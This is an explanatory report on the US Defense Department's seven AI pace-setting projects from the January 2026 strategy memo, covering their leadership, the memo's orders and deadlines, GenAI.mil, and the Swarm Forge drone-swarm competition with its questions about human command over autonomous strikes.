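# The Pentagon's seven pace-setting AI projects of January 2026: what each commits the department to do

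## Where the seven projects came from and who runs them

The pace-setting projects are seven artificial intelligence (AI) programmes of the US Department of Defense, ranging from drone swarms to chatbots for office staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set them up as a group on 9 January 2026, when he signed a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which the Department of War (2026) released on 12 January. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" fighting force. To help create it, the projects are meant to show the rest of the department how fast AI work should go and to push through the groundwork that all such work depends on, described in the memo as "foundational enablers": infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent.

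President Trump rebranded the Department of Defense as the Department of War by executive order in 2025, but only Congress can change its legal name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). "Secretary of War" and "Secretary of Defense" therefore refer to the same post, and DoW and DoD to the same institution.

Hegseth released the strategy together with two other memos. One reorganised the department's innovation offices, and the other split Advana into three parts. Advana was a large data platform that had outgrown its original purpose of supporting a financial audit. On the same day, Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX in Texas. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the official account by Lopez, reports that he named Cameron Stanley to lead the office behind the projects. He also announced that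 Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil, the department's website for AI tools, which had opened the month before. The six projects other than GenAI.mil were new to the public, as Breaking Defense noted in *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026), and Hegseth gave each a single sentence.

| Heading in the memo | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | A competition in which elite units and technology companies find, test and scale ways of fighting with and against AI |
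| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the kill chain |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | AI-driven simulation that feeds into both development and operations |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | A faster route from studying an adversary's equipment to fielding a weapon, "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | A shift in deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
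| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Leading commercial AI models for three million civilian and military personnel |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying AI agents in administrative work |

In the table, an "AI agent" is software built on an AI model that carries out several steps of a task by itself, such as searching, comparing and drafting. The "kill chain" is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result; a short version is "find, fix, finish". Agent Network uses AI agents in the kill chain, so it most directly raises the question of what people still decide for themselves.

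Some of the other descriptions are obscure even to specialists. Breaking Defense called Project Grant the most mysterious of the seven, and guessed that Open Arsenal might mean rapidly updating weapons' software and data files to counter enemy technology as analysts discover it. On the official website, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley leads, repeated the memo's wording almost unchanged for every project except GenAI.mil.

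### The chain of responsibility

Hegseth heads the department. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, under him, manages the defence budget and the department's daily business; the Department of War's *Deputy Secretary of War* page dates his swearing-in to 17 March 2025. Emil Michael is Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer. The projects' leaders must demonstrate progress to Feinberg and Michael every month. The CDAO reports to Michael, and its task is to get the projects data, computing power, models and permissions. Each project is also supposed to have its own leader and a sponsoring organisation elsewhere in the department.

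That organisation can be a combatant command, a military headquarters that directs operations in a region or a function. The Army, Navy and Air Force recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them. The CDAO's *Organization* page records that the office launched Swarm Forge with Special Operations Command and Agent Network with Indo-Pacific Command, which covers China and the Pacific. A combatant command can also be the "transition partner", the unit that takes over a project's product and uses it. The transition partner matters because a tool that works in a demonstration has no military value until a unit adopts it.

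The department formed the CDAO in 2022 by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Chief Data Officer and the Advana programme. Its head at first reported directly to the department's top leadership. In August 2025 Michael took control of the CDAO and of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the department's outpost in Silicon Valley. One of the January memos confirmed the change, put several more innovation offices under Michael's supervision and replaced three coordinating bodies with a single group under his lead.

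Two former heads of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center doubted that this would work as planned. Jack Shanahan, its founding director, told Breaking Defense that the alignment made sense but that the roles of the chief technology officer, the DIU and the CDAO were becoming less distinct, and he predicted friction. His successor, Mike Groen, agreed. The law gave them some support, because the DIU reports to the Secretary by statute, which Hegseth cannot change by memo. In October 2026 Travis Metz took over the DIU while its director, Owen West, went on leave to work on another initiative. A source told Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, that both men would report directly to Hegseth. So the single chain of command under Michael is firmer for the CDAO, and hence for the seven projects, than for the DIU.

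Stanley had worked on military AI before. He led Project Maven, the department's pathfinder programme for AI in intelligence and targeting, in 2021 and 2022, and he came to the CDAO from Amazon Web Services. His principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, oversees the execution of the seven projects. Under them the office followed the memo's three headings, with one deputy for each. CDAO's *Leadership* page, in a version from before November 2026, had these names:

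- Davey Gibian for warfighting, a former chief technology officer of Army Special Operations Command;
- Rob Malpass for intelligence, who had earlier worked at the software company Palantir and on the White House economic staff;
- David Jin for enterprise, in an acting capacity, who had led the rollout of GenAI.mil.

The same page listed programme directors for two large systems outside the seven, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform. The first is Palantir's software for command and intelligence work, and the second is one of the three successors to Advana. The page listed none for the seven projects, although Hegseth had made "single accountable leaders" part of the standard the projects were to set.

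Less information has been made public since then. In September 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, websites and job titles. The CDAO so became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which was based on the department's announcement. The office runs the same programmes as before, and the new name does not mark any technical advance. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence. The January memo and most documents about the projects use the older name, CDAO.

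The renaming came with a new website, and on 24 November Vincent found only two people on its leadership page, Stanley and Mapes. Department spokespersons would not say who held the other senior posts. An anonymous source said that the director of the Maven Smart System had left that job and that several other senior roles were empty. Gibian, Malpass and Jin may still be in place in December 2026, but the department has not confirmed it. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, told Vincent that a reorganisation is normal but that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Who is in charge matters even more for the seven projects, because they were designed to make individuals accountable.

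Recent reporting suggests that the senior officials are the same as in January. Vincent's October report had Hegseth as Secretary. Michael gave an interview that month as a senior department official and a member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Feinberg's position looked less secure. Stone, Banco and Jeans (2026), in *Exclusive-White House reviews candidates to replace Hegseth deputy Feinberg, sources say*, reported in September that the White House had sounded out senators about possible successors, in a review that was under way in June and continuing in late August. His departure would remove one of the two officials who receive the projects' monthly progress reports.

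### What came before

*Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (Defense One, 2026) counts Hegseth's memo as the department's third AI strategy in four years. The Biden administration released its version on 2 November 2023 (Demarest, *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*, 2023). The two strategies differ in their treatment of ethics, which led to a separate quarrel, but they otherwise have a lot in common, including a call for rapid adoption of commercial AI models across the military.

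The new strategy differs from the 2023 one mainly in sequence. The 2023 strategy's "AI Hierarchy of Needs" put first what the department needed to use AI on a large scale, above all good data. Hegseth nearly reversed this order. His projects start at once, and the department is to build the data access, computing power and policies as the projects need them. Defense One also judged the new strategy far more specific about how adoption should happen, and the seven projects are a large part of the reason.

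Several of the projects continue earlier work. Task Force Lima, a department study group on generative AI, finished in December 2024 after identifying the areas where such models looked most useful. The CDAO and the DIU then set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to run pilots in those areas. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists areas that partly resemble the 2026 projects: decision support, operational planning and uncrewed systems for warfighting, and finance, personnel and procurement for administration.

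The closest forerunner of Agent Network is probably Thunderforge, a DIU project from March 2025. Scale AI leads it, with Microsoft and the defence firm Anduril as partners, and the first tools were meant for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. Staff officers spend hundreds of hours planning a large operation, which means collecting unit readiness reports, transport timetables, bridge load limits and other information from systems that do not work together. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, Thunderforge's language models would pull the important details from such documents and draft plans for officers to review. The software would also run wargames of alternative courses of action. Scale AI promised that people would always oversee the tools.

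In the summer of 2025 the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four developers of leading AI models. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil that December. The department already had suppliers, a platform and a planning prototype when Hegseth signed the memo. He added a short list of priorities, with deadlines and senior officials to oversee them.

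### Contracts and classified networks

Much of the public information about the projects comes from the department's procurement process. In a solicitation, the government publicly describes what it wants and invites companies to submit proposals. A solicitation is good evidence of what officials are looking for, and often of how they plan to test it, but it does not show that any company can supply it. The next step is a prototype agreement, in which the department pays a company to build and demonstrate a trial version under a legal authority that avoids most ordinary procurement rules. If the trial succeeds, the department can often move to production without another competition. The Thunderforge award and the four agreements of 2025 were prototype agreements. A signed agreement shows that the department has committed money up to a ceiling, which is usually well above what it has spent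 so far.

Secrecy also limits the evidence. The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do, and runs separate computer networks for classified material. "Controlled unclassified information", such as personnel files or technical drawings, falls below these levels but is still not for general release. The department gives each cloud service an "impact level", a number that indicates the most sensitive data the service may hold. Impact Level 5, or IL5, covers controlled unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret.

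These ratings explain a difference between two official accounts of GenAI.mil. In the memo, Hegseth promised AI models "at all classification levels". *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the Department of War's press release of 12 January, described access at IL5 "and above". The site was then cleared only for unclassified data, so both phrases described a plan. The difference hardly matters to an office worker drafting a routine letter, but a tool that stops at IL5 is of little use to a targeting officer, who works almost entirely on classified networks.

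Public evidence about the seven projects is uneven. The 2026 entries in the CDAO's history of itself cover only GenAI.mil, Swarm Forge and Agent Network. This report covers the memo's terms first, then the projects in order of how much evidence there is for each. Swarm Forge comes first, with a detailed solicitation and field trials. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are next, with usage figures and contracts. They are followed by Agent Network, which has a launch announcement, and Ender's Foundry, which has a research solicitation. Open Arsenal and Project Grant come last because the department has published little about either beyond its one-sentence description.

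## What the memo's text obliges the department to do

Secretary of Defense Hegseth addressed his strategy memo to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of defence agencies. They work under him and must carry out the orders in it. The memo cannot bind companies or Congress, or override a law.

How strongly Hegseth's memo commits the department depends on the verb. The strongest form is "I direct", which occurs fifteen times, counting "I also direct". "Will" also commits the department, usually to a procedure. For example, progress on the projects "will be demonstrated monthly". "Must" mostly prescribes attitudes, as when Hegseth writes that "we must internalize" that military AI is a race.

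The memo is fairly exact about how the seven projects should run but vague about what they should produce. None of its fifteen orders specifies what a project must build. Seven of the orders go to the CDAO and cover data, measurements, deliveries of new models, experiments, procurement criteria and policy guidance. The project descriptions are phrases with no main verb, such as "Accelerating AI-enabled simulation capabilities", which give a direction but no point at which the work is finished.

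Early readers interpreted the strategy differently, probably for this reason. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, calls it an "execution road map" that will soon shape contracts. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* describes several directives as so general that individual employees would end up deciding what they meant, and suggests that some of the projects might duplicate work already under way. The law firm's reading fits the orders on data, models and reporting, while Forecast International's fits the projects themselves.

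### Seven descriptions, two targets

| Project | Wording in the memo | Product it implies | Number or time | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | "Competitive mechanism" to "discover, test, and scale" | Repeated contests that yield new tactics and equipment | None | Which units, which machines, how a winner reaches the troops |
| Agent Network | "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" | AI agents for planners and battle staffs | None | Which steps a person must approve |
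| Ender's Foundry | "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" | Simulations that exchange results with developers and with units in the field | None | How closely a simulation must match reality |
| Open Arsenal | "turning intel into weapons in hours not years" | A fast process from studying enemy equipment to a weapon | Hours | When the clock starts and stops, what counts as a weapon |
| Project Grant | "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" | Unclear, possibly a way to measure how an adversary reacts | None | Whom to deter, from what, and how to tell |
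| GenAI.mil | "at all classification levels" | Commercial AI models on the department's networks | Three million people, all levels | The date, the models, whether access alone is enough |
| Enterprise Agents | "Building the playbook" | Shared methods for making and deploying office agents | None | Which work, how fast, how secure |

Only Open Arsenal and GenAI.mil have targets an outsider could check, and both are less firm than they look. To test Open Arsenal's "hours not years", one would need to know when the clock starts and stops. It could start when troops capture a missile, or when analysts finish their report on it months later. It could stop when an engineer has a design, when a jammer receives new software, or when a unit has a new weapon. Hours are plausible if Breaking Defense guessed right that the project is about updating software and data files, but not if it includes manufacturing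 a new missile.

GenAI.mil is meant to put AI models "directly in the hands" of three million personnel, on networks from unclassified to Top Secret. Taken literally, this is impossible, because people without a security clearance may not use the classified networks. The sensible reading is that each network should offer the models to everyone allowed on it, which an inspector could verify. But Hegseth set no date, and "directly in the hands" could mean that personnel use the models or only that they have access to them.

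The other five descriptions set no target. Swarm Forge's does not mention drones or any other machine, and someone who read only this text might take the project for a series of war games. Agent Network's extends to the "execution" of the kill chain but does not mention human approval. Project Grant's has not become clearer with time. When Mapes, Stanley's deputy, went through the projects in a May 2026 interview for Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026), he explained in plain terms that Agent Network would put AI agents into command systems such as Maven, but for Project Grant he repeated the memo's phrase.

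### GenAI.mil in the memo and in the press release

In its 12 January release, the Department of War's press office repeated the memo's wording for six projects but rewrote the entry for GenAI.mil. In the memo, Hegseth referred to "America's world-leading AI models" without naming a company. The press office promised "frontier generative AI models, like Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok", and changed "all classification levels" to "Impact Level (IL-5) and above".

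The word "like" makes Gemini and Grok examples, so the department could drop either and still do what it announced. Hegseth said in his speech that day that Grok would go live "later this month", but it did not join the site until 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

The change of level matters more, because even Level 6 stops at Secret. Under the memo, the project is incomplete until people on Top Secret networks have the models too, whereas an unclassified service and a Secret one would arguably satisfy the press release. Hegseth also made the broader promise in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, where he spoke of leading models "on every unclassified and classified network", and "very soon". In May, Mapes still described models for all classification levels as a plan.

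The press office also cut the memo's words about "experimentation and transformation", leaving access as GenAI.mil's only purpose. Access is much easier to deliver than a change in how people work. Officials are accountable for the memo's version, because a press release is not an order. But the CDAO used the press release's wording on its own website, so anyone judging the project needs to know which version an official claims to have fulfilled.

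### Duties common to all seven

Hegseth was much more specific about how the projects should operate. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the format comes from Project Maven. He argued that the Pentagon's "programs of record", its established long-term programmes, suit large scale but not speed. Maven began in 2017 with one urgent problem: analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for signs of a threat. Engineers joined them, studied how they worked and built software that flagged objects of interest. The pace-setting projects are supposed to repeat this approach, though none of the seven descriptions identifies a problem as narrow as Maven's.

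Each project is to have an "exemplary program leader" and a sponsoring organisation, but Hegseth named neither. Stanley later called Indo-Pacific Command a "co-lead" for Agent Network and Project Grant, which is hard to reconcile with the memo's "single accountable leaders". If either project fails, the CDAO and the command can each blame the other.

Hegseth may have chosen the word "demonstrated" deliberately in the rule on monthly progress, because he asked only that progress on the department's other AI efforts "be reported". Read literally, the memo requires a project leader to show Feinberg and Michael something each month, and a slide presentation would probably not qualify. Hegseth did not require anyone to publish the results or pass them to Congress.

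The most demanding of the common duties is to hold a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. "Transition-partner user(s)" must carry it out, so a company cannot send its own engineers to run it. This matters because many prototypes work well only for the people who built them. But the memo sets no standard for passing, so a user could meet the requirement by trying out a rough early version. The department still missed the deadline, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

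The CDAO must also measure how fast the projects move. Hegseth ordered metrics for "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" and left the office to define them. Deployment velocity is presumably the time it takes for finished software to reach troops and be used. Operational cycle time is presumably how long one round of a military task takes, for instance from spotting a target to deciding how to respond. In his speech, Hegseth gave Stanley's team 30 days to produce the metrics, but the memo does not include that deadline.

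This arrangement has two weaknesses. The CDAO defines the measures that Feinberg and Michael use to judge the CDAO's own projects, and a project can do well on both measures with a tool that is quick but often wrong. Hegseth separately ordered metrics for "mission impact", which could correct for the second weakness if the office finds a good way to measure that impact.

The last common duty requires the CDAO to make the foundational enablers that the projects obtain (data, computing power and permissions) available to programmes across the department "in real-time". If Agent Network's developers get approval to connect an AI agent to a logistics database, for example, other teams should be able to use the same connection without starting again. This sharing is the main argument for concentrating on seven projects in so large an organisation, and it means that a project could miss its own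 goals and still be useful. It is also the hardest duty for an outsider to verify, since shared database connections are rarely reported.

### Orders to the rest of the department

Most of the memo's dated orders go to people outside the seven projects. Counted from 9 January, the main deadlines were these:

| Deadline in 2026 | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Military departments, combatant commands, defence agencies and field activities | Choose at least three projects each to "fast-follow" the seven |
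| 8 February | Military departments and other components | Give the CDAO their current data catalogues |
| 8 February | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | Appoint an AI Integration Lead |
| 10 March | Every component | Submit a plan for hiring and developing AI staff |
| 9 April | CDAO | Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a criterion for buying models |
| 8 July | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services |
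| 9 July | The seven projects | Hold the first demonstration by transition-partner users |

Hegseth meant the fast-follow order to spread the pace of the seven projects. It requires at least three projects from every command, department and agency, which should have produced dozens more. The CDAO ranks them "by speed and impact" and reports on them monthly, so a commander whose projects lag will appear near the bottom of a list that Feinberg and Michael read. But the order only requires them to identify projects and give them priority, so a command could comply by relabelling three things it was already doing. The memo provides no money for new ones. In May, Stanley told the subcommittee that fast-follow efforts were "already underway", but gave no number or list.

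#### Access to data

The data orders have more force. Hegseth repeated a May 2021 requirement that the department's components keep catalogues of their data, and he gave the CDAO new power to direct the release of any department data to cleared users who have a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that turns down a CDAO request must justify its refusal to Michael within seven days, and he either resolves the matter or takes it to Feinberg. Previously, the person asking for data often had to make the case for access. Hegseth applied the same approach to intelligence data, through the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security.

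In the speech, Hegseth went further and said that Feinberg could reassign or dismiss staff, or withhold money, if offices kept blocking access. The memo contains no such penalties. Hegseth added the words "within the statutory limits". Those limits include Titles 10 and 50 of US law, which govern the armed forces and national security, including intelligence. He complained about data stuck behind "Title 10 or Title 50 stovepipes", and he can change the department's own habits and policies for applying those laws, but he has to obey the laws themselves.

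#### The Barrier Removal Board

Michael is to convene the Barrier Removal Board every month. The board has authority "to waive non-statutory requirements", meaning rules the department made for itself in directives, instructions and manuals, not laws passed by Congress. It can also send obstacles upwards for immediate resolution. Hegseth listed the areas where he saw obstacles: data sharing, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and the "authorization to operate", the security approval that software needs before it may run on a department network.

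A project leader could ask the board to waive a test that is holding up the project's software, but the board can do so only if the test is required by department policy and not by Congress. Both policy and law can govern a single process. Authorizations to operate have long been a matter of department policy, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 adds "mandatory timelines" for the officials who approve cloud services. The board can simplify the department's paperwork for such an approval, but it cannot suspend those timelines. Congress and Hegseth want much the same thing here, since the timelines also press officials to act quickly.

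Lawfare contrasts the memo with more cautious provisions in the act, including a framework for assessing AI, and suggests that the department may implement the framework with less attention to safety than its text implies. That concern seems realistic. The board has no power over statutes, but the department usually writes the detailed rules for implementing them, and those rules are non-statutory.

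Hegseth's memo does not specify who sits on the board, how long a waiver lasts, whether anyone must keep a record, or what should replace a safeguard that the board removes. Tillipman, a professor of procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo has no "compensating controls", such as closer monitoring of a system that skipped a test. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 legal comment, adds that a waiver takes judgement and that the department is losing the experienced procurement staff who could exercise it. Hegseth also did not exempt any category of rule. The department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems is policy, so on the memo's wording alone the board could waive it.

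There is a good case for a body that removes non-statutory barriers. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy overall, consider the removal of many such barriers long overdue. They object that the department has not built up the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly.

#### New models within 30 days

Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange a delivery schedule with AI companies "that enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Strictly read, this requires the office to make rapid deployment possible, not to put every new model into service. That is narrower than most summaries of the order, and Kane and Chaudhry describe it as required adoption. The surrounding sentences lend their reading some support, since Hegseth also wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

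Thirty days would be a drastic change. Microsoft took 18 months to offer GPT-4 in its government cloud for Top Secret work, according to Forecast International. A company has to install the model on approved servers, security officials have to authorise it, and somebody should test whether it does the intended job. Hegseth did not explain how to fit these steps into a month, or whether the limit is the same for an unclassified website and a Top Secret network. The memo's next sentence may matter most to the companies. It makes rapid delivery "a primary procurement criterion", so a developer that cannot keep up may lose future contracts.

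President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for the most advanced models "without delay". It gives the national security agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so that they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month rule to this document as well, but its published text has no such figure, so the 30-day rule rests on Hegseth's authority.

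#### Money that follows use

Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and what difference the systems make to their missions. The results should "principally" determine future funding and which systems to retire.

Use is much easier to count than impact, which could distort the comparison. A chatbot open to three million people will record high usage within weeks, while Open Arsenal might have only a few dozen users and still matter a great deal in a war. Unless the CDAO weighs impact heavily, the system favours GenAI.mil over almost everything else on the list.

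### Money, end points and the classified annex

A directive is good evidence of what a leader wants and whom he holds responsible. It is weak evidence that the work will be funded, because Congress decides what the department may spend, and no evidence that the work will be delivered. Trump's memorandum includes the standard clause making it "subject to the availability of appropriations". Hegseth's has no such clause, but the same constraint applies.

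The memo lists three possible sources of money: the existing AI budgets of the services and other components, the One Big Beautiful Bill (the 2025 budget law), and a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" of withheld funds. It gives no sums for these sources and no budget for any of the seven projects, so a reader cannot tell from the memo alone whether Project Grant is a large programme or a handful of analysts.

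Hegseth also did not specify what would make a project complete, or when the CDAO should hand it over to its transition partner. He told the CDAO to start by enabling the projects in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and he called the seven "initial", so he evidently expected more. Stanley said in May that his office had "launched" all seven, which indicates that work had begun, but without a definition of completion we cannot measure how much remains.

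Some of the missing details may be in a classified annex. Hegseth sent it separately to the memo's recipients and ordered them to accelerate the "special initiatives" in it. That phrase sounds more like additional programmes than further details of the seven projects, but the annex could also contain targets or budgets for the seven.

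## Swarm Forge: the solicitation and the field trials

On 16 March 2026 the CDAO set out how Swarm Forge, the memo's "competitive mechanism", would work. In its solicitation, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), the office asked companies for groups of small drones that can divide a mission among themselves and offered selected entrants the chance to show them at a field event.

Swarm Forge starts from the CDAO's claim that the United States lacks both "the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robots in large, coordinated numbers. The inventory is the machines themselves, and doctrine is the agreed way a force fights, including who controls a group of forty drones, when a commander should commit them, and how to keep them away from friendly infantry. The CDAO blames old equipment, slow purchasing, and research methods that don't produce anything usable in time.

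Pilots are scarce too. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, now common in Ukraine, is a small craft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Normally one pilot flies one drone. In *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test* (Biggs, 2026), Lorenz Meier, who runs the drone software company Auterion, says that Ukraine has a massive pool of trained FPV pilots and that the US, Britain and Germany could not quickly build one. Software that lets one person direct many drones would ease the problem. Meier sells such software, but the point seems sound.

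DARPA, the department's long-range research agency, ran six field experiments with swarms of air and ground robots between 2017 and 2021, according to its *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). If the CDAO is right about today's shortage, those experiments gave troops little equipment. It is therefore fair to judge Swarm Forge by whether it moves swarms from trials into use.

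### From white paper to swarm package

The competition has five steps, which the CDAO set out in the solicitation and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* described in more detail:

1. A company submits a five-page white paper and a "quad chart", a one-page summary in four boxes. The deadline was 17 April, a month after publication.
2. Officials choose whom to invite. They may use AI tools to help assess the papers, but people make the decisions.
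3. The chosen companies take their drones to a Crucible, a field event where troops, engineers and companies work on machines, software and tactics together. The CDAO plans one every quarter.
4. After the event, officials narrow the field and make awards.
5. The result is a "validated swarm package", ready to pass to a military unit in 90 days or less.

Five pages take little effort to write, which helps small companies that have never sold to the Pentagon. Mapes told Federal News Network that he wanted to attract such firms. But evaluators cannot tell from five pages whether a swarm flies, so nearly all the selection has to happen at the Crucible.

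The package has five parts. The CDAO lists them without definitions, so the right-hand column gives the most natural reading.

| Part of the package | Probable content |
|---|---|
| Integrated platforms | Drones with their sensors, radios and payloads fitted |
| Mission software | Programs for a particular task, such as searching an area |
| Coordination logic | The rules by which the drones share out the work |
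| Interfaces | The controls through which an operator gives orders and sees results |
| Tactics | Instructions on when and how a unit should use the swarm |

The most interesting item is tactics, which soldiers are supposed to develop while engineers are still changing the software. Normally a company delivers a machine and the buyer then works out how to fight with it, which can take years. Developing the two together goes part of the way towards supplying the missing doctrine, although DefenseScoop noted that the CDAO did not explicitly address how Swarm Forge would resolve the doctrinal problems it had complained about. Tactics for one package cover how a platoon uses its drones, but not how many such platoons a division needs.

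The CDAO does not specify in its overview how many successful runs a swarm needs to count as "validated", who certifies them, or when the 90 days begin. If the 90 days run from the end of the June Crucible, the first packages were due on 24 September 2026. "Ready for transition" is also an easier target than "in use", because somebody still has to pay for production, train the operators and keep spare parts in stock.

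### What the swarms had to do

The solicitation covers drones weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), which make up the two smallest of the US military's five size groups. Companies had to offer technology at readiness level 6 or above on the government's nine-point scale, meaning at least a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions. Each company had to fly at least four drones at once.

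The minimum of four drones is modest. Auterion's Nemyx software ran a swarm of 20 during an army exercise in Hawaii in November 2025 and ten drones from three manufacturers in Munich that December, as Janes reported from the company's announcements. Meier told Biggs that Auterion had shown 22 with the Marine Corps. A minimum of four lets small firms enter and is enough to test whether drones divide up tasks. It shows little about mass, which the CDAO says the country lacks, because crowded radio channels, collisions and an overwhelmed operator are problems that arise with forty or four hundred drones.

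The CDAO was stricter about variety. It wanted heterogeneous swarms, in which drones from several vendors coordinate under shared control, so several models from one manufacturer would not count. The aim was to let a unit replace a lost drone with whatever is available and to prevent any manufacturer from locking the department in. But if all the drones run on one company's software, the department still depends on a single supplier for the most important part. The solicitation's phrase "multi-vendor UAS command, control and autonomy" (UAS means unmanned aircraft systems) could be read as also requiring different companies' control software to work together, which would be much harder to build.

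Swarms also had to operate where communications are jammed, patchy or absent. According to DefenseScoop, the CDAO asked for navigation without GPS, for instance by camera, and for decentralised control, so that losing one drone does not stop the rest. AI agents on the drones would assign roles, so if a drone searching the eastern side of a village goes down, the others should notice and divide its area among themselves without waiting for an order.

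The missions ranged from aerial reconnaissance to "find, fix, finish", the short form of the kill chain. The CDAO was also open to swarms that defend against other drones, relay communications or deceive an enemy, and to components that would help other companies' swarms. It wanted the drones to behave in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning the same order may produce different movements on different days. This makes a swarm harder for an enemy to predict, but also harder to test, because testers need many flights to learn the range of things it might do.

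### "Minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command"

On human involvement, the CDAO asked for "minimal operator intervention required for swarm control" and for the swarm to remain under "meaningful human command", two requirements that are in tension.

The two are compatible if intervention means flying the drones and command means deciding what they are for. An artillery commander orders a battery to fire without aiming each gun. Auterion described much the same division of work in the demonstration it took part in that January. The operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation, spacing and the final approach to the target. An operator who does both is plausibly in command, even with very little to do in between.

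Two other requirements make this harder. The CDAO asked for "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions that include "find, fix, finish", where "finish" means attack. It also wanted swarms that keep working when communications fail and an operator can no longer approve a target or call off a strike. Suppose an operator sends six drones into a valley to look for armoured vehicles, and jamming then cuts the link. The designers could have the drones return, strike only vehicles the operator had already marked, or attack anything their software classifies as an armoured vehicle. All three designs need minimal intervention from the operator. The third is under human command only if the original order counts as the command for every later strike.

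That view is defensible, because commanders already authorise force against a kind of target in a given place for a given time, and such a narrow order leaves a person responsible. The argument is weaker when the order depends on software that recognises targets. The CDAO wanted the swarm to be able to adjust its "confidence thresholds" during a mission, meaning how sure the software must be before it labels an object a target. With a lower threshold, the swarm finds more targets and makes more mistakes. Changing the threshold could therefore alter what the commander had in effect authorised. DefenseScoop's account leaves unclear how far the operator controls the threshold and how far the software learns it in the field.

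The department's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. The CDAO's phrase "meaningful human command" differs from the directive's standard and is closer to the "meaningful human control" that many campaigners want in an international treaty.

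Under the directive, a weapon's classification depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. In the valley, the drones are semi-autonomous if they strike only the marked vehicles, but autonomous if they go on to select other targets themselves.

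This classification determines whether a weapon needs the directive's special review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain defensive systems under an operator's supervision, which might cover some anti-drone swarms. Other autonomous weapons need approval from a panel of three senior officials before formal development and from a second panel of three before fielding. Michael sits on the first panel as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He also supervises the CDAO, so he would be judging weapons that his own organisation is under orders to produce quickly. Deputy Secretary Feinberg may waive the review when the military need is urgent.

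A review by three senior officials would be hard to fit into 90 days, so companies have a reason to design swarms that are semi-autonomous, or to describe them that way. The directive might not apply to Swarm Forge until late in the project, because a range demonstration is neither formal development nor fielding. The department may also have changed or waived the 2023 terms by the time the first package reaches a unit.

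### The strike at Camp Blanding

The first public event under Swarm Forge's name took place on 8 January 2026, the day before Hegseth signed the memo. A small group of troops at Camp Blanding, a military base in Florida, launched four FPV drones, some carrying plastic explosive, towards a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), which drew on a Pentagon video, reports that a lead drone guided the other three and that the targets blew up at almost the same time. "Kinetic" means that the drones physically destroyed their targets.

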